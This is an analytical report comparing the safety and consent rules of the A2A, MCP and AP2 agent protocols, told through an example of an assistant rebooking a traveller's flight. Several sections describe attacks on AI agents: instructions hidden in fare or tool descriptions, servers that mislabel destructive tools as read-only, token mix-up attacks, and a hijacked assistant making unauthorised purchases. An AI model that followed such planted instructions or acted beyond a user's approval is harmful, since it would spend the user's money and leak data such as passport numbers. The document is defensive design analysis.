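The authorization rules protect the traveller fairly well from other customers. The airline's agent must check authorization for every operation, so a stranger's assistant cannot read or cancel her rebooking with only the task's ID. The agent must do this before running any database query that could reveal that the task exists.

These rules restrain her own assistant much less. Each agent's operator decides what a caller may do, and MAY take OAuth scopes into account. An airline could comply with the specification and still treat any valid token as permission to change all of her bookings. The specification also has no general rule against an agent passing on more authority than it holds.

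The specification calls user approval "in-task authorization." Suppose the airline's agent has found the $900 seat and its operator wants a confirmation before the sale. If the agent asks for the confirmation through A2A, it must use a task, move that task to the auth-required state and, in most cases, explain what it needs. The specification mentions human approval before "a destructive action" as one use of this procedure. But it does not require the agent to ask, so completing the sale without confirmation would not violate the specification.

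The assistant's duties are even looser, as it is expected only to resolve the request "in some way". It may ask the traveller, contact another agent or service, or handle the request itself. The airline could therefore receive an approval that no person gave, even though both sides fully followed the specification.

Requests for approval can also pass through a chain of agents. If the airline's agent has delegated work to a hotel's agent and the hotel's agent pauses for approval, the airline's agent can pause its own task and pass the request back to the assistant. Every agent in the chain could read a credential sent back through it in A2A messages, so agents must arrange to receive such credentials outside A2A unless the parties have negotiated another method. A credential sent inside a message SHOULD work only for the agent that requested it. MuleSoft documents an arrangement in which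 the client returns an access token inside the message.

The airline also can't tell from an A2A message alone who gave an approval, or whether a person gave it at all. A2A messages contain no information about the identity of the user or the client, according to Agentic Portal's *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, a copy of the project's documentation. That information has to come from the credentials in the request's headers. A2A does label each message with a role, but the "user" role covers everything the client sends, whether the traveller typed it or a model wrote it.

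### Taking authority back and keeping records

The specification lists revocation as a good practice, alongside changing credentials periodically. A2A has no message that lets the traveller or her assistant withdraw authority. She would have to do that through the airline's login server, if the server allows it. Cancelling a task stops that job but leaves the token valid for the next one.

The rules on records are also only recommendations, and the specification doesn't define what an audit trail should contain. If the traveller disputes the $900 charge a month later, the obvious evidence would be the messages in which the two agents agreed on the fare. But the server decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and clients MUST NOT rely on it to keep the important ones unless the two sides have arranged this separately. A careful assistant would keep its own copy, but the airline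 would have little reason to accept it as proof, since the specification doesn't require either side to sign its messages.

One of the few MUSTs about logs is that they leave out credentials and personal data unless these are needed and properly protected. This is a reasonable privacy rule, but an operator that followed it and ignored the SHOULDs would keep very few records.

### Hidden instructions and other bad behaviour

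An airline or an attacker could place an instruction to the assistant inside a fare description. The specification's closest rule against this is a requirement to sanitize content "to prevent injection attacks". It appears near the end, in a registration form for the data format used by one of A2A's three standard bindings (different ways of carrying the same messages). Developers whose agents use only the other two bindings could reasonably conclude that the requirement doesn't apply to them.

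The wording also fits older injection attacks better than attacks on AI agents. In a typical injection attack on a website, the attacker enters database commands into a form, and software can recognise and neutralise the special characters. A hidden instruction to an AI agent is written in ordinary language, so a filter can't simply remove it. For example, "this is the last seat, book it now" may be an honest fare description or a manipulation. Ghumare advises developers to treat even the Agent Card as untrusted, because its descriptions also enter the client's model.

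The specification sets no limits on how an agent reasons, bargains or spends. This follows from the specification's principle of "opaque execution", under which agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools. The principle benefits businesses such as an airline that doesn't want to reveal its pricing logic to a customer's software. It also makes rules on behaviour hard to check, because the other side can observe only the messages. Such rules are easier to check if the messages have to include evidence, such as a signed statement of a traveller's spending limit.

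### Extensions

Developers can add such features through extensions. Each extension has its own identifier. An Agent Card lists the extensions that the agent supports and marks each one as required or not. A client uses a request header to name the extensions it wants. In the specification's examples, one extension adds the client's location to a request for nearby restaurants, and another attaches sources to a research summary.

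Suppose somebody wrote an extension under which a client MUST send proof of its user's approval with every purchase. If the airline's card marks the extension as required and the assistant doesn't declare support for it, the airline's agent must return an error, and the purchase stops. The project's Go software kit, documented on pkg.go.dev, includes a ready-made error for this case that reads "extension support required".

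If the assistant requests the extension and the airline's agent doesn't support it, that agent SHOULD ignore that part of the request and carry on without it. The assistant cannot mark the extension as "required", as the airline can. It can only read the airline's card beforehand and refuse to deal with an airline that doesn't list the extension. An airline can therefore enforce a safeguard through an extension more easily than a customer can.

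If the client asks for a version of an extension that the agent doesn't support, the agent must not switch to an older version on its own, which gives some protection against unnoticed downgrades. A separate protocol that runs alongside A2A covers payments, where proof of approval matters most.

### How the rules changed between 2025 and version 1.0

A2A's first documentation was less strict than the current text. An undated early copy hosted by Glama uses only a lower-case "should" for servers authenticating every request. By May 2025, version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* used "MUST" for both encryption and authentication. Version 1.0 kept both requirements, so they have been mandatory for most of the protocol's existence.

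In version 0.2.1, an agent that needed more credentials SHOULD use the auth-required state. Version 1.0 changed this to a MUST and described the procedure in more detail. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) presents the ability to stop in the middle of a task and ask for authorization as an addition in 1.0, but the auth-required state already existed in 0.2.1. The rule is conditional in both versions, so the change binds only agents that have decided to ask for authorization.

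Version 0.3, from July 2025, added a signature field to the Agent Card, but signing was optional and remained so in version 1.0. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 specified exactly how to create and verify signatures. Before that, two programs could follow the specification and still compute different strings from the same card, so a valid signature could fail verification.

Authorization rules also became stricter, although this compares guidance with a specification. Google's 2025 guidance, *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, used SHOULD for authorization based on the caller's identity. The specification now requires an authorization check on every operation. Version 1.0 also added a way for clients to list their tasks, and it requires agents to filter the list, which would otherwise expose other customers' rebookings.

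The clearest tightening concerns OAuth. Agent News Watch, summarising the release notes in March 2026, reported that version 1.0 dropped two older methods of obtaining a token. In one, the user gives the client her password, a practice OAuth was meant to end. The other, the implicit flow, returns the token through the browser, where other software has more chances to steal it. The release added a method for devices that are hard to type on and support for PKCE, which stops a thief from exchanging a stolen authorization code for a token.

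None of these changes weakened a safety rule, but only some require anyone to do more than before. Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, a copy of the project's own overview, lists maturity and standardisation as the first of the release's four themes. In the summary of their talk at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026), two maintainers likewise described the release as a deliberate choice of "maturity over reinvention". This priority probably explains why version 1.0 made existing safeguards more precise and left most of the optional ones optional. In April 2026, the roadmap in the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* still listed security best practices among future work.

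The new rules also took time to reach working software, because 1.0 changed the message format and older programs could not read it. The project's JavaScript kit reached 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification, and MuleSoft moved its connector from 0.3 to 1.0 in August. Many of the project's kits still support the older version. An agent must treat a request that doesn't state a version as a 0.3 request, so a client that omits the version can end up using the 2025 protocol unintentionally.

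### Limits on what an approval covers

The specification kept changing after the 1.0 release, and by August 2026 it had a passage on what an approval means that wasn't in the April text. According to Ghumare, an agent must not treat the auth-required state as authorization in itself, or assume that a credential obtained during one pause also covers later messages in the same task. If the traveller approves a $150 change fee, the airline's agent can't take that as approval for a seat upgrade ten minutes later.

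AGNTCY points out that the same passage does not specify what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how anyone revokes it, and considers this a serious omission. An agent may pursue a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. Attaching the permission to one task, rather than to the agent as a whole, would prevent this. The traveller's assistant, for example, would have authority only to change Friday's flight.

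AGNTCY is hardly a neutral judge, since it has its own identity system to promote and its post explains how that system would fill the gap. Its argument is still good for the rebooking, where the task is narrow and easy to describe. It is weaker for open-ended jobs such as "look after my travel this year", because a permission broad enough for the job would again cover nearly everything. A2A's maintainers could reply that token scopes belong to OAuth and that a second definition in A2A might conflict with the first. But leaving scopes to OAuth would let each airline decide how broad a permission is, as it does now.

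Version 1.0 does not require two other safeguards that would limit the damage when something goes wrong. Short token lifetimes would soon make a stolen token useless, but the specification sets no maximum and only recommends changing credentials periodically. It also has no rule requiring explicit consent before an agent passes on sensitive data, such as the traveller's passport number. It does require agents to comply with applicable data protection laws, but the airline already had to follow those laws.

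## What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP does not require servers to authenticate requests, whereas A2A requires them to authenticate every one. Authorization is "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations", according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), but developers who choose to use it must follow strict rules about tokens. MCP only recommends user approval, and the central sentence about it has not changed since Anthropic released the first version of the protocol in November 2024.

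The current revision of MCP, which Anthropic has given to the AAIF, is dated 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol (2026) plans the next revision for 30 March 2027, according to a roadmap it updated in November. Its July release announcement says developers download the project's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Anything the specification leaves optional is therefore optional for a great many programs.

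### Host, client and server

The host is the application a person uses, such as the traveller's assistant. The Agentic AI Foundation gives Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application, as an example. A host contains clients, each of which connects to one server, a program that offers tools and data. A server can run on the user's computer, where the host starts it and exchanges messages with it directly (a method called stdio). It can also run on someone else's machine, which the client reaches over HTTP, the protocol of the web.

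Suppose the assistant wants to know whether the traveller is free on Friday morning. As Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes it, a tool call goes like this:

1. The client asks the calendar server for its tools. The server returns a list in which each tool has a name, usually a description, and a schema that says what input the tool expects. One might be "find_events", described as "Lists events between two times".
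2. The model reads the list, picks "find_events" and fills in Friday's date. MCP's term for this is "model-controlled".
3. The host can show the traveller the call and let her refuse it. This happens inside the host, and no MCP message is involved.
4. The client sends the server the tool's name and the input.
5. The server runs the tool and returns a result, perhaps "Dentist, 9:30", which the client gives to the model.

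The server may request more information or a confirmation instead of returning a result. The client then collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached.

The model reads both the tool descriptions and the results, so an attacker could hide an instruction in either. The message in step 4 has no field that records whether anyone saw or approved the call.

### The safety rules from MUST to MAY

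Tools are formally optional in MCP, since a server could offer only documents. In the table, a rule is mandatory if it applies to everyone who uses tools, and conditional if it depends on a further choice, such as using authorization.

| Rule | Operative words | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Let a person refuse a tool call | "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" | Recommended |
| Ask before sensitive operations | Clients SHOULD "prompt for user confirmation" | Recommended |
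| Show the user what a call will send | Clients SHOULD "show tool inputs to the user" | Recommended |
| Let a server ask the user something during a call | "MAY respond" with a request for input | Optional |
| Distrust a tool's annotations | "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted" | Mandatory, except for trusted servers |
| Control access to tools | Servers MUST "implement proper access controls" | Mandatory |
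| Clean up what a tool returns | Servers MUST "sanitize tool outputs" | Mandatory |
| Use authorization | "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations" | Optional |
| Accept only tokens meant for this server | "MUST NOT accept or transit any other tokens" | Conditional |
| Refuse expired tokens | "MUST receive a HTTP 401 response" | Conditional |
| Keep an audit log | Clients SHOULD "log tool usage for audit purposes" | Recommended |
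| Run the login server | "beyond the scope of this specification" | Out of scope |

For tool calls, most of the MUST requirements apply to the server and most of the SHOULD recommendations apply to the client. This is awkward for users, who can choose their assistant and see how it behaves but cannot check whether a remote server sanitizes its output.

The rule requiring "proper" access controls is also hard to reconcile with optional authorization. The specification does not define "proper." A weather server might properly admit everybody, and an operator with something more valuable to protect could claim the same.

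The MCP specification defines normative security requirements, some of which are a year older than the Internet-Draft that Syed posted in June 2026. That draft, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), wrongly claims that the specification "does not define normative security requirements". *The MCP Security Implementation Playbook* dates one of them, the mandatory binding of tokens to one server, to the middle of 2025.

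### Labels that a server writes about itself

Annotations are optional labels that describe a tool's behavior, such as whether it only reads data. A host could use them to decide when to ask the user for approval, for example before a deletion but not a search. A dishonest server could then label a tool that deletes the user's calendar as read-only, and the host would allow the call without asking.

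The mandatory rule on annotations blocks this route if the host knows which servers to trust. The rule doesn't specify how the host should determine this. A server's name doesn't help, because servers report their own names and the protocol doesn't verify them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) recommends against relying on those names for security decisions.

The rule also mentions only annotations. A tool's description is a separate field, which the model has to read to choose a tool. IntuitionLabs' *MCP Server Permissions Architecture* (2026) lists "tool poisoning", or hiding instructions in such text, among the documented weaknesses of MCP servers. The closest safeguard is a recommendation that clients validate tool results before the model reads them, so a host could meet every MUST requirement and still give its model a poisoned description.

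### What a server owes once it uses tokens

Developers who support authorization still have some choice in how they implement it. Over HTTP, implementations SHOULD follow MCP's OAuth rules, but a client and server MAY agree on their own scheme. Local servers that use stdio SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth rules and should instead take credentials from the environment they run in.

Suppose the airline offers its booking system as an MCP server and follows the rules. The assistant's first request arrives without a token, and the server refuses it and says where to find the airline's login server. The assistant then asks for a token and MUST name the booking server as the place where it will use it. The traveller logs in through her browser and approves. From then on the assistant MUST send the token with every request, in a header and never in the web address. (A2A, by contrast, allows an API key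 in the address.)

The booking server MUST check that the login server issued the token specifically for it. Without this check, a dishonest hotel-deals server could take the token that the traveller's assistant sent it and use it at the airline. Auth0, a company that sells login services, gives this risk as the reason for naming the intended server.

The protocol also bans servers from forwarding tokens they receive to other services. For example, a travel server may not receive a token meant for an airline's booking system and pass it on. The Model Context Protocol's draft security guidance warns that doing so can defeat controls such as rate limits and traffic monitoring, which may depend on whom the token was issued for. To access the airline's system, the travel server must use a separate token meant for that system.

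These protections depend partly on a login server that MCP does not control. Binding a token to one server works "when the Authorization Server supports the capability", according to the security requirements of Model Context Protocol (2026). The assistant must name the booking server whether or not the login server supports this. If the login server ignores the name, the token contains nothing for the booking server to check, and a strict server would have to refuse it.

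The rules on how much access a client may request are weaker. Clients SHOULD ask only for the scopes they need. If a call requires more, the server can list the missing scopes, and the client can send the user back to approve them. The client SHOULD then request its earlier scopes together with the new ones, to avoid losing any. This is convenient, but the assistant's permissions tend to accumulate over the course of a trip. The procedure has no step for giving up the right to change bookings once Friday's flight is settled.

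### How the authorization rules developed

The Agentic AI Foundation explains that Anthropic first designed MCP for one application talking to a local server process. A program on the user's machine has little need for a login page, and the first version had no OAuth framework, but remote servers made one necessary. Pull request 133 in the MCP repository added a page to the draft on authorization for servers reached over the web, and the March 2025 revision included such a page.

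Authorization was already OPTIONAL in the draft page, remained so in the June 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025), and is still OPTIONAL now. With each revision, the project has tightened the requirements for developers who choose to implement it.

The protocol's June 2025 revision bound each token to one server. It also removed the default addresses where a client could look for a login page, according to Descope (2025), which also sells login services. A server must now publish a file giving the location of its login server. In November 2025 the project added a second way to find a login server's details and a procedure for requesting extra scopes later. The scope procedure came from Specification Enhancement Proposal 835 (SEP-835), according to the project's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2025).

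The July 2026 revision added a defence against mix-up attacks, through SEP-2468. An assistant may deal with dozens of servers, each with its own login server, and an attacker can exploit the confusion:

1. The traveller connects her assistant to the dishonest hotel-deals server, and the assistant begins a login there.
2. The hotel-deals login server sends her browser on to the airline's real login page.
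3. She recognises the airline, logs in and approves. The airline returns a code to the assistant.
4. The assistant still believes that it is logging in to the hotel-deals server, so it sends the airline's code there. The attacker can now try to exchange the code for a token to her bookings.

Under the new rule, before the assistant opens the browser, it records which login server should reply. It MUST discard any reply that names a different server. In announcing the release candidate, Model Context Protocol (2026) called this a "low-cost mitigation" for an attack that is more common where one client uses many servers.

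The rule still has a gap because login servers only SHOULD include their name in the reply. If the name is missing and the server has not announced that it includes it, the assistant proceeds. The project expects to make the name mandatory in a later revision and urges operators to start sending it now. Hardt made the same compromise over encryption in 2012, but this time the maintainers have announced the expected change in advance.

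The same revision changed how an assistant identifies itself to a login server. Under the older method, a program could register automatically and receive an identifier without anyone at the airline reviewing it. The project has deprecated this method in favour of one in which the assistant's developer publishes a file at a web address, and that address serves as the identifier. The airline therefore learns at least which domain the assistant is associated with. SEP-2352 also requires an assistant to keep the credentials it gets from each login server separate.

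All of this strengthens the conditional rules, but only for operators who opt in. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) points out that a remote server that requires no authentication "is not a misconfiguration" and conforms to the specification. Waxell sells security products for agents, but its reading of the specification is correct.

### Tracing and revocation without sessions

Until July 2026, a client and a remote server opened a session with a handshake, during which the server could issue a session ID that the client had to send with each later request. The operator then had to either route those requests to the machine that had issued the ID or share session records among all its machines. The new revision removes the handshake (SEP-2575) and the session (SEP-2567). Every request now carries all the protocol information a server needs, so any of the operator's machines can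 answer it.

The maintainers made the change to improve scaling, and safety was at most a secondary concern. But the change makes it harder to reconstruct what an agent did, because an operator can no longer group the traveller's requests by session ID. As a partial replacement, the revision standardizes the names of three fields for trace context, a set of identifiers that follows one piece of work from program to program (SEP-414). If every program records these identifiers, an investigator can follow a call from the assistant through the MCP server to the airline's booking system.

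However, these fields are optional, and they show the route a call took, not who asked for it. Clients SHOULD give their name with each request, but a client can claim any name. For the disputed $900 fare, a trace could establish that the assistant's call led to the charge, but not that the traveller agreed to it.

Clients must now put the name of the tool they are calling in a header. A company that routes all its traffic through a gateway can therefore log or block calls to a tool such as "buy_ticket" without opening the message. Servers reject a request if the header and the message do not match.

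Because sessions have been removed, revocation depends entirely on the token. The assistant sends the token with every request, and the server must refuse it if it is invalid or expired. Once the traveller withdraws her permission, the next request can fail, but only if the server can detect the withdrawal. A server that checks only the token's signature and expiry date will keep accepting it until it expires. The login server determines how the traveller withdraws permission, and the specification does not cover how that server works.

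Servers that need to keep information between calls now give the model a handle, such as an ID for a seat on hold, which the model sends back later. Withdrawing an access token doesn't cancel the hold. On a server without authorization, the handle is the credential, so anyone who obtains or guesses it can use it. The specification's advice to make such handles hard to guess and limit their lifetime is explicitly not binding. Akamai, which sells network security, warns that attackers can exploit servers that use predictable IDs or fail to check the state that clients send back. The maintainers removed a command for listing long-running tasks on the grounds that, without sessions, they could not safely limit the list to one client's tasks.

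The roadmap acknowledges a more basic weakness in the project's rules on delegated authority, which rely on a user being at a browser to give consent. More and more calls come from agents whose users aren't present, or from agents that start other agents and should give them narrower authority than their own. Existing servers often rely on pasted-in API keys and long-lived refresh tokens, which keep working until somebody remembers to cancel them. A planned working group is to standardise how agents identify themselves and delegate authority. It is also to finish DPoP, a method that requires a program to prove that a token belongs to it, so that a thief can't use a stolen one.

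### Why approval is a recommendation

According to the specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. The wording is identical in the first version (Model Context Protocol, 2024), the November 2025 revision and the current version. It recommends that a human be able to refuse calls, which is weaker than requiring that a human be asked about every call. Separate recommendations cover confirmation prompts and a visible sign when the model uses a tool.

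The specification's introductory text has used stronger wording. A copy that the blog ritzinmobileworld (2025) posted in January 2025 states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". The "must" is in lower case, so by Leiba's rule it has no special force, although ordinary wording can still be binding. The same text says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level" and recommends that developers build consent into their applications. The November 2025 introduction by Model Context Protocol (2025) still stated its consent principles in lower case. This wording leaves it unclear whether consent before a tool call was required or only recommended, and the capitalised SHOULD is the safer guide.

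The maintainers base their case on that admission and on the variety of hosts. An MCP message looks the same whether or not a person approved it, so a server cannot detect a host that skipped approval. A chat window can show an approval button, a voice assistant has to ask aloud, and a program that sorts invoices overnight has nobody to ask. The specification therefore lets developers choose "any interface pattern that suits their needs". *The Human Gate* (Wang, 2026) calls the omission deliberate.

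Companies use this freedom in different ways. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes an arrangement in which an administrator authorizes a connection once and the company's staff inherit the access. Wang describes a TrueFoundry product in which a gateway holds a tool call until somebody approves it, so the host can't skip the approval. A rule that every user must approve every call would forbid Anthropic's arrangement and produce the prompt fatigue that the IETF blog post warns about.

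The project has meanwhile made it easier for servers to get input from users. A tool can now pause mid-call and return a question such as "Delete 3 files?" without keeping a connection open. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data. SEP-2260 requires that a server send a user questions only while it is handling a request from that user's client, which earlier versions only recommended. A server therefore can't send an unprompted request for the user's card details.

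Critics reply that permission to connect is being used in place of approval for specific actions. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, published by a vendor of access-control software, argues that OAuth provides delegated access but cannot determine whether a particular tool call should run at a particular moment. The traveller's token may allow the assistant to buy tickets, but MCP only recommends asking her before the assistant buys this $900 ticket.

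### A local calendar and a stranger's server

Suppose first that the assistant runs on the traveller's laptop and starts a calendar server there. The maintainers' position holds up well here because the traveller chose both programs and no other organisation needs proof of her consent. If she wants a warning before the assistant deletes an appointment, she can pick a host that gives one. She can't tell from MCP compatibility which hosts do, but she can find out by trying them.

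Approving individual tool calls also protects her less on her own machine than it seems to. The calendar server runs on her laptop and may be able to read her files whether or not she approves a call. MCP's now-deprecated Roots feature lets a client tell a server which folders are relevant, but IntuitionLabs notes that it doesn't confine the server to them. Only the operating system or a similar barrier can do that, so changing the approval recommendation to a MUST would add little protection.

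Now suppose she connects the assistant to a fare-comparison server run by a stranger. The server requires no login, which the specification allows. Its tool "compare_fares" has an input for a passport number, and the model fills it in from her documents. She can stop the call if the host follows the recommendation to show her what it will send. Otherwise, the stranger gets her passport number, and revoking access later won't get it back. The server's mandatory duties don't protect her, because a dishonest operator will ignore them.

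A mandatory rule wouldn't restrain the stranger either, but it would bind her host, whose developers probably want to conform. The argument that the protocol cannot enforce such a rule is therefore weaker than it looks. The project made it a MUST that servers not pass a client's token on to somebody else and that clients distrust a server's annotations, even though neither side can see whether the other complies.

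The better reason for making human approval of tool calls a SHOULD rather than a MUST is that some programs run with nobody present. Schiller's distinction between "MUST implement" and "MUST use" suggests a way to accommodate them. MCP could require every host with a human user to include a way to review and refuse calls, on by default, which the user or an administrator could turn off. An unattended invoice program would be exempt, and a traveller would know that her assistant had the feature. This would be difficult in practice because such a rule now needs a matching test in the project's conformance suite before it becomes final (SEP-2484). The project uses that suite to score software development kits, but approval happens in the finished application.

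The rule would also not help an honest airline confirm that its customer really agreed to a purchase. The airline's server can send the prompt "Buy this seat for $900?", but, as in A2A, the acceptance may come from software alone. The roadmap lists "human-presence attestation", a way to tell whether a person is at the client, among topics that may come into scope, but gives no date. Such attestation would show only that someone was present, so the airline would still need evidence of what the customer had agreed to buy.

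## How the Agent Payments Protocol records a user's consent

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) requires this kind of evidence for each purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 as an extension of A2A. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, today's payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy" on a trusted website. That assumption fails when an assistant places the order. If the charge is wrong, it isn't clear whether the traveller, the assistant's developer, the airline or the card company should bear the loss.

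AP2's answer is the mandate, a signed record of what a person authorised. The seller must check it before completing the sale.

### Two mandates and a consent screen

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, defines two kinds of mandate. The Checkout Mandate, which the assistant sends to the merchant, covers what the assistant may buy. The Payment Mandate covers how much the assistant may pay, to whom and with which card. This mandate goes to the credential provider (for example, the traveller's digital wallet), the merchant's payment processor and, where there is one, the card network.

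Either mandate can be closed, meaning it is tied to one purchase, or open, meaning the assistant may choose within set limits. Older articles use different names. Google's launch post, *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open and secure standard for agentic payments*, uses "Intent Mandate" and "Cart Mandate" for what are roughly the open and closed Checkout Mandates.

The traveller gives her consent on a "trusted surface", a screen that might belong to her wallet, her browser or the assistant's app. This screen and every check of a mandate MUST run on ordinary code, with no language model involved, because AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" (prompt injection is the use of hidden instructions to hijack a model). The protocol therefore treats every AI model as a potential attacker, including the one in the traveller's own assistant.

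### When the traveller approves the seat herself

Suppose the airline's agent offers a Friday morning seat for $150 extra while the traveller has her phone in her hand. AP2 calls this a "human present" purchase, and it would go roughly like this:

1. The airline signs its offer, which gives the seat and the price.
2. The assistant drafts both mandates. Each includes a hash of the signed offer, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
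3. The trusted surface shows the traveller what she is about to approve. She agrees, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates.
4. The assistant sends the Payment Mandate to her wallet. The wallet checks it and releases a payment token for this purchase.
5. The assistant sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the airline. The airline checks the signature and compares the hash with its latest offer.
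6. The airline's payment processor checks that the token covers this purchase and takes the money.
7. The airline and the processor each return a signed receipt.

The sequence is only an example, but the checks by the wallet, the airline and the processor are mandatory. If the airline raises the price after the traveller has signed, its new offer has a different hash and the mandate no longer matches. The Payment Mandate also contains the $150 figure, and her wallet has already checked that mandate, so she is not relying on the airline alone.

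### When the assistant buys while she is away

Suppose the traveller is about to board a nine-hour flight and wants the assistant to rebook her connection while she is in the air. She can't approve a particular seat, so she signs open mandates. The Checkout Mandate might name the airline and three acceptable Friday flights, and the Payment Mandate might name her card and a $200 maximum. Both must include the assistant's public key, so a thief who copied them couldn't use them.

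When a seat becomes available for $180, the assistant fills in closed mandates, signs them with its own private key, and sends them with the open mandates that the traveller signed. The wallet checks the price and the card, and the airline checks the flight; a $900 seat would fail the price check. If a verifier doesn't recognise one of the limits, it MUST treat that limit as unmet, and it can ask for the traveller to approve the purchase directly.

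The price limit is part of the Payment Mandate, so the airline's sales agent does not need to see it. This helps the traveller bargain, since an airline that knew she would pay $200 would have little reason to offer her a seat for $120. She loses this advantage if the airline acts as its own payment processor, which AP2 allows.

However, the traveller's protection in this mode depends on which limits she signs. The only limit the specification requires in an open Payment Mandate is a link to its Checkout Mandate. Other limits are optional, so whoever designs the assistant decides whether to include a price cap.

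A requirement such as "home by Friday night" is also hard to express in AP2. Its predefined limits on what an assistant may buy are a list of merchants and a list of items, each with an ID. Another predefined limit covers the payment date, but none covers the travel date. If the traveller sets only an airline and a price, the assistant could buy a Sunday flight for $190 and still pass every check. Developers may define new kinds of limit, but an airline that doesn't support them must refuse the purchase.

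A $200 cap does not stop a hijacked assistant from buying two seats at $190 each. AP2 forbids the assistant to reuse an open mandate unless the earlier attempt has failed. It suggests, but does not require, that ordinary code guard the assistant's key and check each mandate before signing. The wallet, the card network and the processor MAY reject a second purchase. The strict rule therefore binds the assistant, which the protocol treats as a potential attacker, while rejection is optional for the parties better placed to stop the purchase. The wallet at least would see both requests, so requiring wallets to reject the second purchase seems reasonable.

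The documentation is also inconsistent about the unit of the price limit. It defines the limit as a whole number of cents, so $200 is 20000, but the example beside that definition has a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the assistant wrote 20000 and the wallet read it as dollars, the traveller's limit would be $20,000 instead of $200. Version 0.2 is an early release, and the inconsistency is easy to correct.

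### Whose key signs for the traveller

AP2 offers two ways to sign on the traveller's behalf. In the first, an outside issuer such as her bank gives her a digital credential, and the trusted surface signs with that credential's key. An airline that trusts the issuer can accept mandates for many assistants. In the second, the company that supplies the assistant signs with its own key after asking her. This is simpler to set up because she needs no credential, but every airline has to decide which of these companies to trust.

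Under the second method, the airline still has only the developer's assurance that the traveller said yes. This is better than an unsigned message, because it concerns a specific purchase or set of limits and the developer can't easily deny having given it. The developer MUST also keep the key where the assistant's model can't reach it. But if the consent screen is confusing, or a fault causes the developer to sign mandates that nobody saw, the airline would still receive a valid signature.

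### How strong each rule is

The steps below apply to software that uses AP2.

| Rule | Operative words | Step within AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a mandate before a sale | Merchants "MUST receive an appropriate Checkout Mandate" | Mandatory |
| Keep AI models off the consent screen | "MUST be non-agentic" | Mandatory |
| Tie an open mandate to one assistant | "MUST include the agent's public key" | Conditional, for purchases in the user's absence |
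| Put limits in an open mandate | "OPTIONAL" | Optional, apart from the link between the mandates |
| Deal only with trusted assistants | "MAY wish to only work with trusted Agents" | Optional |
| Return a receipt | "MUST return a Checkout Receipt" | Mandatory |
| Store the records and produce them later | "outside the scope of this specification" | Out of scope |
| Give open mandates a short life | "RECOMMENDED" | Recommended |
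| Let the user manage active mandates | "SHOULD provide a mechanism" | Recommended |
| Pass a mandate to another agent | "outside the scope of the current specification" | Out of scope |

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has much stronger consent requirements than A2A or MCP. Its authentication rule covers less than it appears to, because a key shows that the same assistant is using the mandate, but not who built that assistant or whether it is any good. AP2 leaves those questions to the surrounding commerce protocol.

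Revocation remains weak because the specification has no message for telling a wallet or an airline that the traveller has withdrawn a mandate. The assistant SHOULD let her see and manage her active mandates. But if an attacker controls the assistant, deleting a mandate there may have no effect, and she would have to ask her wallet or bank to block the payment. An expiry time would limit the damage. The field is optional, but AP2 recommends the shortest time that lets the assistant finish its task. The sample mandates last one hour, which is long enough to rebook a flight but too short for a three-week wait for a concert ticket.

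EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for payment cards, has proposed "Intent Services" that might help. Under its draft framework, open for comment until 30 September 2026, merchants, banks and others could use these services to register a consumer's authorisation and look it up before, during and after a payment. EMVCo has in mind recurring purchases and cumulative budgets, where a signed mandate alone can't show how much the assistant has already spent. A shared record like this could also show that the traveller had changed her mind.

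### What a valid mandate leaves open

AP2's own threat analysis pairs each attack with a defence. Its defences against tampering are good. For instance, a thief can't attach a stolen Payment Mandate to a different purchase, because the hash ties it to one offer. If hidden instructions steer an assistant towards a bad product, the analysis claims only that the user's limits keep the harm "strictly bounded", which holds provided the user has set some.

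A mandate can't show that the assistant chose well or that the traveller understood the choice. If the airline's agent falsely describes the $900 seat as the last one on the plane, the assistant repeats this and the traveller approves, all the signatures are still valid. On a panel covered by Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*, Lee Campbell, who leads identity work for Android at Google, raised a related concern for merchants, who have to ensure that the agent represents their offers and conditions accurately. An assistant might, for example, fail to mention that a seat is non-refundable.

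In a dispute, a mandate can help either side. If the traveller never approved the $900 seat and the airline has no mandate for it, the airline has broken a mandatory rule and she has a strong case. If she approved it after a false claim, the airline can produce a record she signed. The consent screen is therefore very important. AP2 calls for it to obtain "informed user consent" but doesn't define what the traveller needs to know.

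The protocol also leaves liability rules to the card networks. It supplies evidence that a network can compare with the customer's complaint. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer at K&L Gates, told the Authenticate 2026 conference that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. She welcomed the work on evidence but expected trust to need regulation in the long term. A Sunday flight within the traveller's signed limits is probably a harder case than fraud, since nobody forged or stole anything.

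### An optional part of A2A and of Google's shopping protocol

These rules are mandatory only for those who adopt AP2. The page that defines AP2 as an A2A extension describes an early version (v0.1-alpha), and its MUSTs apply to "agents that support the AP2 extension". An airline's agent can therefore conform fully to A2A and sell the traveller a seat without asking for a mandate.

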